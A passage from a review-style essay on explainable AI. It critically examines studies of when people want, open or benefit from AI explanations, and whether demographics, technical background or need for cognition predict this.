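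Strategic avoidance can account for only some of the skipping. If about 55 percent of people declined an explanation and the bonus changed that by 9 or 10 percentage points, most of them must have had other reasons, such as lacking interest or expecting to learn nothing useful. Chan's random assignment shows that the bonus changed behavior on average, but not which kinds of people it affected most.

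In the survey by Liebherr and colleagues, people gave higher ratings when the AI's decision could affect their own health or money, but in Chan's experiment, a personal financial stake lowered the demand for explanations. The participants' roles probably matter. A driver who faces a high premium can use an explanation to contest it, whereas an explanation may give a loan officer a reason to give up a bonus. A survey in which people imagine themselves only as customers would miss the loan officer's situation.

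### Failing to see what an explanation is worth

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict with fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labeled high risk, and they earned more for accurate predictions. The borrower had been out of work for two years, and participants could buy an explanation that revealed whether this was the reason for the label. They stated the most they would pay, and they bought the explanation only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that amount, so it was in their interest to state what the explanation was worth to them.

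They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the label is based on the gap in half of such cases and on debt in the other half, and 40 percent of borrowers in each group repay. Someone who knows nothing else should always predict default and will be right 60 percent of the time. An explanation would not change any of their predictions, so it is worth nothing to them.

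Suppose that, given the certificate, the chance of repayment rises to 80 percent if the label is based on the gap but stays at 40 percent if it is based on debt. Without the explanation, the best prediction is repayment, which is right 60 percent of the time. With the explanation, a participant can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and be right 70 percent of the time. Ines was in the same position when she overruled the loan tool, because what she knew about the settled debt was useful only together with the explanation.

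Participants did the opposite of what this reasoning recommends. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent after they learned about the certificate, perhaps because they felt they knew enough. It rose by 23.7 percent only when Chan walked them through the logic. Observed demand is therefore a poor measure of benefit, since the people who know a case well may have the most to gain from an explanation and also see the least need for it.

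### Surprise and expectations

The same person can want an explanation at one moment and not at the next. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Gregor and Benbasat (1999), who suggested that users ask for explanations when they notice something abnormal, and Lim and Dey (2009), who found that users requested explanations more often when an application's behavior seemed inappropriate.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities to imagine a household robot doing something unexpected. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation, yes or no. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of a yes by 3.3. For someone with a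 50 percent chance of saying yes, one extra point would raise that chance to 77 percent.

Surprised people rated statements of the circumstances behind the robot's action 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, but rated statements that merely named the action 1.5. The sample was small, and the 120 answers included several from each person. Nobody had to spend time with a real robot's explanation, so the experiment is evidence about what people say they want.

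In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed the behavior of 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took 54 percent as long over the final one.

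That fits the idea that people examine explanations when the AI surprises them, but the time also included thinking about the suggestion itself. The proportional difference did not vary significantly between the groups, one of which saw no explanations. So people may need longer to settle a disagreement whether or not they have an explanation to read.

Spillner and colleagues found more direct evidence that people skip text. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 percent of the participants shown it did not follow it. This figure does not apply to explanations in general, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case and everyone shown it had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. The researchers also concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

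Their data also suggest lasting differences between people, since some consistently took longer than others over the final choice. The measured factors, mainly the form of the explanation and whether the AI agreed, accounted for 47 percent of the variation in (log-transformed) decision time. Allowing for differences between participants and between tasks raised this to 61 percent, and nearly all of the increase came from participants. Familiarity with AI and knowledge of the subject did not predict who took longer. Need for cognition or reading speed might, but Spillner and colleagues included neither in the analysis.

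Doctors, too, may react to surprising advice without turning to the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians as they treated a mannequin with help from a simulated AI. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when it recommended an unsafe dose, averaging 962 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze), compared with 704 when the dose was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

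Expectations can also matter when the result is better than promised. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 227 single Americans to nine versions of a fictitious dating site. Users read that the site normally found five "top picks", then received two, five or ten. They also got a detailed explanation of the site's algorithm, a concise one or none. Detailed explanations raised trust and perceived understanding when the site found more or fewer matches than expected. When it found five, as expected, concise explanations worked better.

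Penn State's *To explain or not?*, a press release about the experiment, gives a somewhat different account. It says a simple explanation was enough when the site found more matches than promised, and only users who received too few needed a detailed one. It also says that expectations affected how much users wanted to know, and that users could request more information. But Sun and colleagues report trust and perceived understanding, not how many people made a request, so the experiment is better evidence about which explanations people respond well to than about when they seek one.

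### How far a rating can stand in for behavior

High ratings and moderate opening rates do not show whether the people who say they want explanations are the ones who open them. If 80 of 100 people say they want explanations and 40 open one, either of the invented patterns below is possible.

| Pattern | Openers among the 80 who say yes | Openers among the 20 who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Answers predict opening | 40 (50 percent) | 0 (0 percent) |
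| Answers are uninformative | 32 (40 percent) | 8 (40 percent) |

In the first pattern, more people say they want explanations than read them, but their answers still identify who might read one. In the second, people's answers are unrelated to whether they read explanations. Researchers need to record both answers and behavior for the same people to distinguish the two. Liebherr and colleagues collected only ratings, and Chan's 45 percent comes from different people in another country and another role.

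Nagendran and colleagues come closest to testing this, although they asked physicians afterward how useful the explanations were, not beforehand whether they wanted them. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. These ratings did not correlate with how often the physicians looked at the explanations, for any of the four types. However, with 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and someone may need only a glance to get what is useful from a clear chart.

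A trait that predicts how important people say explanations are may not predict whether they open them. Suppose that need for cognition correlates at .3 with ratings of importance, and that those ratings correlate at .3 with opening explanations. The correlation between need for cognition and opening explanations could still be anywhere from −.82 to 1. People who enjoy thinking might rate explanations as more important and still open fewer of them, for example because they prefer to work out the answer themselves.

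Ratings are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting what particular people will do. Surprise goes with a greater wish for explanations in the robot survey and with longer deliberation in the student task, so the stated and observed evidence is at least consistent there. Chan's loan officers show that even comparisons between situations can fail when an explanation threatens the person who would read it. A bank can reasonably ask customers whether they think they are owed an explanation. To learn which of its loan officers will read one, it needs records of what they open and how long they spend on it, preferably both when the AI agrees with them and when it disagrees.

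## Do age, gender, education and technical background matter?

A bank already knows its loan officers' age, gender, education and job history. If these facts predicted who wants AI explanations or benefits from them, the bank could decide who should get explanations without asking anyone. So far they seem to predict little. But researchers have mainly tested whether they predict trust, understanding and reliance on the AI, so it is still unclear whether they predict who asks for an explanation or opens one.

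*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people who are younger, more educated or male tend to be more positive about AI. This doesn't show that they are also more likely to want explanations, since a loan officer who is enthusiastic about an AI tool may see less reason to check it.

### Two broad tests

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to act as moderators for a social media platform. An AI had labeled 100 comments as toxic or non-toxic, and participants had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the AI's label and showed their weights in a bar chart. In one comment, a swear word had a weight of .829 and no other word had more than .030.

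The researchers measured age, gender, experience with AI and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and unstable emotions). They compared these eight characteristics with four outcomes. They measured engagement from logs of what participants did with the tool, trust and perceived understanding from ratings, and actual understanding from 12 questions about how the system worked.

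Most of the 32 possible links between the eight characteristics and the four outcomes did not appear. None of the characteristics predicted engagement, and gender and AI experience predicted none of the outcomes. Older participants and those higher in openness did worse on the questions about how the system worked. Together, the eight characteristics accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in those scores and about 5 percent or less in each of the other outcomes. How well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to their scores (a correlation of .01).

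Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, ran a similar test with better measures. They used a 44-item personality questionnaire instead of a ten-item one and added a short test of machine learning knowledge. They also had 149 participants, who judged from census data whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants did this first alone, then with an AI's prediction and a chart of how much each fact had contributed to it. The researchers chose cases that were close calls for the AI, and it was right on only four of the eight.

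Khadar and colleagues recorded how often participants changed their answers, how their confidence and trust changed, and how confident they were in the AI. They also counted inappropriate reliance, which meant switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one or keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. Demographics, experience and personality predicted almost nothing when tested separately. When all the predictors were combined in one linear model for each outcome, only one of 65 coefficients was clearly significant. It showed that people who did better on the knowledge test were slightly more confident in the AI.

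The reliance measure could have hidden an effect. If a trait made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, they would accept wrong advice more often and reject correct advice less often, and the total number of errors might not change.

Neither study had a group that saw the AI's output without an explanation, so both estimated b2 in the earlier model, the difference between kinds of people, rather than b3, the difference in how an explanation affects them. Nimmo and colleagues could find that older people understood the system less well, but they could not test whether explanations help older people less.

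The samples were also too small to rule out weak effects. With 149 people, a correlation has to reach about .16 to be significant, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of .1 only about 23 percent of the time.

### What happens when researchers test many characteristics

Among 65 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about three should come out significant by chance, so the single result from the linear models is very weak evidence that knowledge matters.

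False positives can outnumber real findings even when some of the links exist. If a researcher tests 100 links in a sample of 149 people, and ten of those links are real correlations of .1, about two of the real ones will be significant, along with four or five of the other 90. Roughly two thirds of the significant findings will then be false. The real links that reach significance will also look stronger than they are, because a correlation must be at least .16 to be significant in a sample of this size.

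Khadar and colleagues then fitted more flexible models, which allow curved relationships and include some combinations of traits with experience. Twelve of the 70 terms were significant, when chance would produce three or four. The researchers take this as a sign that earlier studies looked for relationships that were too simple. They may be right, but they turned to these models after the simpler ones had shown little, and they did not adjust the results for the number of tests.

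One common adjustment, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real link.) With 70 tests, the threshold is .05/70, or about .0007, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The two smallest p-values in the flexible models were both .003, and none of the twelve meets its threshold.

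In a simpler flexible statistical model, people who knew more about machine learning less often relied on the AI inappropriately. This link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the other characteristics (p = .895).

### Age

The age difference that Nimmo and colleagues found is less likely to be due to chance. Someone 20 years older scored about 1.1 to 1.3 points lower, out of 15, on the questions about how the system worked. In the model with gender and AI experience, the p-value was below .001, which passes even when the 5 percent threshold is divided by 32 to account for all the tests. In the model with personality traits, it was .005, which would not pass.

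This study found that older people understood explanations less well, although Khadar and colleagues cite it as evidence of the opposite. Their own linear models showed no significant link between age and any outcome, but they did not test understanding, so their results neither confirm nor contradict this finding.

### Gender

In the comment-moderation study, men and women understood the system about equally well. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between men and women. The study recruited 147 men and 89 women on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help.

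One group saw no explanation, and another saw how much each feature had counted toward the AI's prediction. The other two saw counterfactuals, either with single values or with ranges. For example, a single-value counterfactual might give 98 square meters as the living area at which the AI would have predicted 50,000 euros less, while a range might be 92 to 104. In one round, participants made 20 estimates while seeing the AI's prediction. In another, they chose 30 times whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Men's estimates were further from the true prices, and men chose the AI less often.

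Gender correlated with education (.37), age (.22) and the time people took (−.24), so Röber and colleagues controlled for these. They also controlled for AI knowledge and experience, recent experience of buying a house, and the format of the explanation. The gender difference remained. They suggest personality, confidence or anxiety about AI as possible causes, but they didn't measure any of these. For example, anxious people might read explanations more carefully, and confident people might rely too much on their own judgment. The researchers had expected men to rely on the AI more, because earlier research found that men report more trust in AI on average.

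They treat smaller errors as a sign of better understanding. But the AI generally estimated prices better than participants did alone, so people who stayed close to its figure would also have made smaller errors. Men's larger errors could therefore come from relying less on the AI, not from understanding it less. The gender difference was also estimated across all four groups, including the one that saw no explanation, so it is not evidence that explanations work less well for men.

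### Education and technical background

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tests whether background changes the effect of an explanation. The study used charts meant to explain an AI's output. A language model explained the charts in writing, and participants rated their trust and understanding. The written explanations raised trust more among people with more education, but their effect on how well people felt they understood did not depend on education.

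The explanations also increased trust more among people who used AI often, and this result remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment. But the study's two measures of AI experience, everyday use and earlier use of explanation tools, gave opposite results. "Experience with AI" may therefore be too broad to predict much. The outcomes were ratings, so they are not evidence that the explanations benefited users.

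AI training can change what people see in the same explanation. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students taking an AI course with 53 Mechanical Turk workers who had no AI background. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, one only named each action, and one displayed unlabeled numbers that showed how highly it valued each available action, but not why.

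Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on all five. The untrained group also tended to rank it first, but its lead over the robot that named its actions was significant only for friendliness. The groups differed more over the other two robots. Untrained people had about twice the students' odds of ranking the robot that named its actions higher, while students had about twice the untrained group's odds of ranking the robot that displayed numbers higher.

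The students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements but thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults if the robot failed. Some untrained participants were impressed because they couldn't understand the output. One wrote that because it made no sense to them, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more so. Technical training may thus make people like an explanation more without helping them judge its worth. However, the researchers also recruited the two groups differently, and the groups probably differed in age and occupation, so training may not account for the whole difference.

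The written comments in the income study are consistent with this. People with more machine learning experience were more likely to say they had leaned toward the AI's opinion (correlations of .28 to .33) and to mention the explanation chart (.18 to .21). Since the AI was wrong half the time, Khadar and colleagues say it is unclear whether this helped them.

### Comfort with technology and personality

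Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, compared people who saw explanations with people who did not, so they could test whether individual differences changed the effect of explanations. Their 224 American participants looked at 60 blurred photographs of objects and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with an AI's label for each. The AI labeled 48 of the photographs correctly. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw empty explanations, such as that an object was a trophy because it looked like one, and a third saw real reasons, such as a gold-colored cup and a white square base.

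People who were less comfortable with everyday technology and people high in neuroticism agreed with the AI more when it gave no explanation. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. The effect of a real explanation on agreement rose by 0.27 points for each extra point of comfort with technology and fell by 0.13 points for each extra point of neuroticism.

Pias and colleagues conclude that such users prefer less information and that designers should not give them explanations. But agreement is a doubtful measure of preference, because nobody in the experiment chose whether to have an explanation. It is also a poor measure of benefit, because one label in five was wrong and the analysis did not separate agreement with right labels from agreement with wrong ones. An explanation that made anxious people doubt the wrong labels would have helped them. The empty explanations had nearly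 the same effects as the real ones (0.21 and −0.15), which suggests that people were reacting more to the extra text than to the reasons in it.

In the other notable personality result, people higher in openness understood the comment-labeling system less well, which is surprising because openness includes curiosity. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement error, since their ten-item questionnaire is known to be less reliable for openness than for the other traits. They also did not measure need for cognition, so the result is a poor guide to it.

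### Culture

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), a systematic review, lists cultural differences that might affect which AI explanations people prefer. When explaining behavior, Korean participants wanted more information about the context than Americans did. Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations of indeterminate situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones. Western participants tended to group objects by rules and East Asian participants by similarity. Western users might therefore prefer rule-based AI explanations, and East Asian users example-based ones.

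These findings come from research on how people reason and explain behavior in general. The idea that they extend to AI is still a hypothesis, and AI researchers have paid little attention to it. According to AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a summary of the review, researchers showed no awareness of cultural differences that might matter in 93.7 percent of the studies examined. The studies of income predictions and blurred photographs recruited only in the United States, so they could not have detected differences between countries.

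### Direct causes or stand-ins

A characteristic can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose Paul is 58 and misreads the loan tool's bar chart because nobody taught him to read one. His age would help predict the mistake, but a short lesson would fix it. Researchers can check for this by adding a measure of knowledge to their statistical model. If age matters only because older people know less about charts or AI, the coefficient for age should then shrink toward zero.

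The age and gender differences both remained after researchers controlled for AI experience. But participants rated their own experience, which is a poor measure of knowledge. In the income study, self-rated knowledge of machine learning and explanation tools correlated at only .29 with scores on the knowledge test. Older participants rated themselves lower than younger ones (−.26) but scored about as well (−.07). Controlling for self-ratings therefore removes only part of any difference in knowledge. Nimmo and colleagues also mention skill at reading graphs, which they did not measure, as a possible influence.

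Education was no better as a stand-in for technical knowledge, with a correlation of .01 with the test scores. These correlations might be higher in the general population, because Khadar and colleagues included only people who had answered at least half of the knowledge questions correctly. Even so, a bank that wants to know which officers can read a chart would do better to ask them to interpret one than to check their degrees.

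Personal stakes are harder to rule out, because participants in these experiments had little to lose. Outside the laboratory, women might want explanations from a hiring tool more than men do if they have more reason to suspect that it discriminates against them. A survey that found such a gap would not show whether it came from gender or from the risk of unfair treatment. Researchers could separate the two by also asking about a tool that puts men and women at equal risk. If the risk caused the gap, the gap should disappear for that tool.

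## Do people who enjoy thinking prefer AI explanations?

If loan officers' ages and degrees do little to predict which of them want AI explanations, a bank could ask how much they enjoy thinking. People high in need for cognition might want explanations more because they welcome more to think about, or less because they have already worked out the reasons themselves. Early studies reported differences in both directions, but most of the recent ones have found none.

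### Songs and cameras

Much of the early evidence comes from recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products. In *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019), Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had 71 Spotify users make a 15-song playlist with each of two versions of a music recommender. In both versions, users set sliders for qualities such as tempo and danceability, and the system suggested songs. Only one version had a "Why" button beside each song, which opened a bar chart comparing the song's qualities with the user's settings. Participants rated their confidence in each playlist from 1 to 5.

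People low in need for cognition were more confident about the playlist they had made with explanations available, while the highest-scoring quarter were more confident about the one they had made without them. Millecamp and colleagues suggest that low scorers had not thought much about why the songs suited them until they saw a reason in the chart, whereas high scorers already had. Some written comments fit this idea. Three high scorers said they didn't need the button, and another complained that the explanations had exposed "an arbitrary algorithmic decision". But one person in the lower-scoring half also found the button useless, because they already knew why the system had recommended the songs.

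The result comes from one question among many. The researchers tested five traits against at least ten outcomes, including trust and satisfaction, and need for cognition was the only trait that changed the effect of explanations on any of them. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the smallest of ten p-values has to be below .005 and the smallest of 50 below .001. The result's p-value was .003, so it passes only if we leave out the tests of the other four traits. Millecamp and colleagues say they adjusted their p-values, but their test statistic gives .003 before any adjustment.

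Confidence in a playlist is also a poor measure of whether people want explanations. How often participants clicked the button and how long they kept the charts open measure demand more directly. The researchers recorded both, but reported no link between either and need for cognition.

The team ran a follow-up in 2020. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, report that it found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived the explanations. The team thought this might be because the follow-up always showed explanations instead of putting them behind a button. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, cite the same follow-up as finding that need for cognition affected how often and in which situations people required an explanation. Both findings can be true because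 they concern different outcomes.

In a separate experiment, *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues (2019) analyzed the answers of 291 people who chose either a song or a digital camera from a fixed list on a mock-up screen. Each person used one screen without explanations and one with them. One explanation design compared the product's features with the user's preferences, another drew on the ratings and preferences of similar users, and a third combined the two. Participants rated how well the information supported their decision, how satisfied they were with their choice, and how good the recommendations seemed.

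Need for cognition moderated the ratings for songs (p = .009) but not for cameras (p = .65). Among people choosing songs, high scorers rated the first design more favorably than low scorers did on all three outcomes, contrary to the pattern for playlists. For the other two designs, the direction of the difference depended on the outcome. Millecamp and colleagues suggest that the trait matters less for cameras because everyone thinks hard about a purchase when a bad choice is expensive, although participants in the experiment weren't spending their own money.

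The result for songs is hard to interpret. The test had 99 degrees of freedom (the number of separate effects tested at once), or 33 for each outcome, which suggests that the researchers treated nearly every distinct need for cognition score as its own category. Treating the score as a number would have taken two degrees of freedom for each outcome. With 33, a test can be significant because people who scored 56 happened to differ from people who scored 57, even without an overall trend. The researchers also did not directly test whether the moderation differed between songs and cameras, and finding one significant and one nonsignificant result does not establish that it did.

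### Loans

Cau and Spano ran a more thorough test with 288 adults recruited online. After eight practice cases, each participant approved or refused eight loans and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. Five of the six groups had help from a real machine learning model, which was correct on five of the eight loans. One of these groups saw only the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy. The other four also saw an example-based, feature-based, rule-based or counterfactual explanation. The researchers measured need for cognition with the six-item scale and split the sample at the median score of 3.5.

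Participants who saw explanations ranked three parts of the screen by importance to their decision. Both low and high scorers put the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI information (the prediction, confidence and accuracy) last. Cau and Spano had expected high scorers to rank the explanation second, but they had expected low scorers to rank it last.

This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because Cau and Spano tested the order within each group and did not compare the groups directly. The test statistic was about twice as large for high scorers (324 versus 159), which means they agreed more closely on the order if the groups were similar in size.

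The overall ranking is hard to reconcile with the results broken down by the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, people ranked its information above the explanation, and when it was unsure, they ranked the two about equally. Each person saw four loans of each kind, so the explanation should not come out clearly ahead on average.

High scorers were no more accurate than low scorers (p = .78) and did not find the decisions easier (p = .47). The results were the same when the researchers used the full range of scores. A large accuracy advantage for people who enjoy thinking is unlikely in this task. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from odds of a correct decision about 15 percent lower for high scorers to about 25 percent higher. If low scorers were right 60 percent of the time, this range would mean high scorers were right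 between 56 and 65 percent of the time.

But this comparison measures the overall difference between high and low scorers (b2), so explanations could still have helped one group more than the other (b3). Cau and Spano could have estimated b3 because one of their groups saw AI advice without explanations, but they report only b2.

### Job applicants and curiosity

People in the loan study could not decline an explanation. In an earlier experiment, which Cau and Spano (2025) reported in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants judged job applicants and got help from the AI only if they asked for it. Cau and Spano measured participants' need for cognition and two kinds of curiosity. One was epistemic curiosity, the desire for new knowledge. The other, measured with the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory-II, was how far people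 seek out new experiences and accept uncertainty.

None of the three traits predicted accuracy or overreliance, but people who scored higher on the inventory asked for AI help less often. They were also more confident, as were people higher in need for cognition. People who asked for help were less confident. Curious people may have asked less because they already felt sure of their answers, or because they preferred to work them out alone. Cau and Spano suggest that asking for help may itself reduce confidence. They found these links in unplanned analyses, so a new study needs to test them.

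Need for cognition measures how much people enjoy thinking, so it may miss the kind of curiosity that leads them to look things up. Jach, Murayama and Lavelle-Hill (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, found that some curiosity traits predict demand for information in general. Need for cognition might therefore be too broad to predict who opens an AI explanation, even if a narrower trait would.

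Cau and Spano later combined data on 242 people from the loan and job experiments in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025). They compared feature-based explanations of the particular case with rules or broader summaries of how the model works. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of explanation type on overreliance depended on people's need for cognition. The table shows the overreliance rates that the paper's coefficients imply for the hiring task.

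| | Rules or broader summary | Feature-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 81 percent | 62 percent |
| High need for cognition | 67 percent | 80 percent |

Feature-based explanations made people who scored low on need for cognition less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice, but made high scorers more likely to follow it. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details discourage low scorers from simply copying the AI, whereas high scorers think more about the details and convince themselves that the AI is right. If so, reading an explanation carefully can increase overreliance.

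The evidence for this reversal is thin. The analysis used only 133 decisions, fewer than the number of participants, and the p-value was .041. The odds ratio for the effect of feature-based explanations on overreliance was about five times as large for high scorers as for low scorers, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that factor runs from about 1.1 to 25. The paper's text also reports much lower rates than the coefficients imply (28 and 11 percent for low scorers, 17 and 24 percent for high scorers) and does not explain the discrepancy, although the direction is the same. The data come from the two earlier experiments, so the result is not independent evidence.

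### Robots

Kopecka and colleagues asked whether need for cognition predicts which explanations people find useful. Their 468 British participants read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot and rated one explanation for each action on a scale from 1 to 7. Some explanations gave a belief behind the action. For example, the robot prepared a meal because it was close to the usual mealtime. Others gave the robot's goal, gave both a belief and a goal, or only restated the action.

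Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people high in need for cognition would prefer explanations that gave beliefs, because beliefs are harder than goals to guess from an action. But need for cognition was unrelated to how useful people rated any type of explanation. Most people preferred explanations that gave both a belief and a goal. This preference was stronger among people who tend to trace behavior to the interaction between a person and the situation. How people think about causes may therefore matter more here than how much they enjoy thinking.

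Need for cognition did not predict how highly people rated the robot's explanations. People who liked the robot rated every type of explanation higher, even the type that only restated the action. When Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of these empty explanations from their ratings of the others, the link with liking the robot disappeared. These people rated generously and did not especially value real explanations. Need for cognition did not predict the adjusted ratings either.

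Need for cognition could have had an indirect effect on the original ratings that was not visible in the statistical model. Kopecka and colleagues cite earlier research in which need for cognition strongly predicted a positive attitude to service robots. If people who enjoy thinking rate explanations highly because they like robots, then in a model that includes both variables, the effect will appear as an effect of attitude.

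### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Cau and Spano point out in their loan paper that most differences between people with high and low need for cognition had appeared when people had to open an explanation or make a first decision alone. The table compares the studies by whether people had to open the explanation. It leaves out the reanalysis, which reuses earlier data.

| Study | Explanation appears | Outcome | Difference by need for cognition |
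|---|---|---|---|
| Millecamp and colleagues, playlists | On request | Confidence | Yes |
| Follow-up on music (2020) | Always | Perception of explanations | No |
| Millecamp and colleagues, songs and cameras | On request | Ratings of the system and choice | Songs yes, cameras no |
| Gajos and Mamykina, nutrition | Always | Learning | Yes |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Always | Accuracy, difficulty, ranking | No |
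| Cau and Spano, job applicants | On request | Accuracy, overreliance | No |
| Kopecka and colleagues, robot | Always | Usefulness | No |

On-demand explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference between people with a high and low need for cognition. Gajos and Mamykina found that people with a high need for cognition learned more even though everyone saw the explanation. In the study where people judged job applicants, participants had to ask for help, but the two groups showed no difference in accuracy.

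Putting an explanation behind a button could still make its average effect differ between high and low scorers, because one group may open it more often. Suppose reading an explanation raises anyone's rating of a tool by 1 point, and 60 percent of high scorers open it but only 20 percent of low scorers do. Offering the explanation would then raise the average rating by 0.6 points among high scorers and 0.2 points among low scorers. Kopecka and colleagues cite a study of a tutoring system in which low scorers paid less attention to explanations. But different opening rates could explain the playlist result, in which low scorers gained more, only if low scorers opened the charts more often.

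Task difficulty may also be why the playlist and loan studies got different results. Cau and Spano argue that need for cognition predicts less as tasks become more complex. Their participants weighed eleven facts about each applicant in an unfamiliar field, and explanations gave them more to read. In the maze experiments described earlier, Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise found no moderation by need for cognition when the task was hard. Under the cost-benefit account, too, the trait should matter only when an explanation is worth reading for some people and not for others. But the playlist and loan studies differed in much more than difficulty, so researchers would need to test this by varying difficulty within one experiment while keeping the screen and the outcome the same.

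High stakes are a weaker explanation. Cau and Spano describe the loan task as high-stakes because participants earned a bonus, but the bonus was £0.12 for each correct decision, up to £0.96 on top of a £2.70 payment. A bonus of less than a pound seems unlikely to have made everyone think equally hard.

Cau and Spano also note that earlier studies of need for cognition used simulated AI systems, often with advice that was always correct. A simulated system can offer unusually clear explanations, which might give careful readers more to gain. But the positive and negative results do not divide by whether the system was real. The playlist study found a difference using real Spotify recommendations, while the mazes used a simulated AI and showed none.

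The studies differ more in the outcomes they measured, which may explain some of the apparent conflict. An explanation can make low scorers feel surer of a playlist, help high scorers learn more about food and leave both groups equally accurate about loans. These results don't contradict each other. The reanalysis is harder to reconcile with the others because it found a difference in overreliance, while the job experiment, which supplied part of its data, had found none. The reanalysis covered only cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, so the difference might be real but limited to those cases, or it might be a chance result in a small part of the data.

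### Median splits, short scales and overlapping traits

Several of these studies split people into high and low scorers at the median. On a six-item scale, changing one answer by one point changes the average score by 0.17. In the loan study, two people who scored 3.33 and 3.50 could therefore land in different groups after giving nearly identical answers, while someone who scored 3.50 would share a group with someone who scored 5.

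A median split also wastes information. If scores follow a bell curve, the split shrinks a correlation by about a fifth, which is like discarding 36 percent of the sample. The 288 people in the loan study would then provide about as much information as 183 people with full scores. Cau and Spano criticize median splits themselves, and they also found no difference when they used full scores, so the split does not explain their result.

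The cutoff for a "high" scorer also varies between samples. The median was about 3.05 per item in the study of songs and cameras and 3.5 in the loan study, so someone averaging 3.2 would have been a high scorer in the first and a low scorer in the second. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used scales of different lengths, but their "low" groups probably contained rather different people.

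Shorter scales add random error. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If every item is equally good, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a scale with k items as

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between two items. Suppose that r is one third. The 18-item scale then has a reliability of .90, a six-item scale .75 and a three-item scale, the length that Kopecka and colleagues used, .60.

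Random error makes a real link look weaker. If the other variable is measured without error, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true correlation of .20 would appear as about .19 with 18 items, .17 with six and .15 with three. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 215, 260 and 325 people respectively. Short forms usually keep the best items, so the correlation may weaken less than these figures suggest. With 468 participants, the robot study was large enough to detect a weak link even with three items, so its null result is stronger evidence than most null results.

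Another problem is that need for cognition overlaps with other traits. In the British sample described earlier, it correlated at .45 with openness, and in the job experiment it was moderately correlated with both kinds of curiosity. If researchers measure only need for cognition, they may attribute an effect of curiosity to it. If they put several related traits in one model, each coefficient reflects only what that trait does not share with the others, and the estimate becomes less precise. With a correlation of .45, a study that adds openness to the model needs about 25 percent more participants to estimate the effect of need for cognition equally precisely.

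### Why moderation takes so many people

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Cau and Spano planned the loan study to have this much power for medium-sized effects, such as a clear overall difference between high and low scorers. It is much harder to detect a difference in how much explanations help the two groups.

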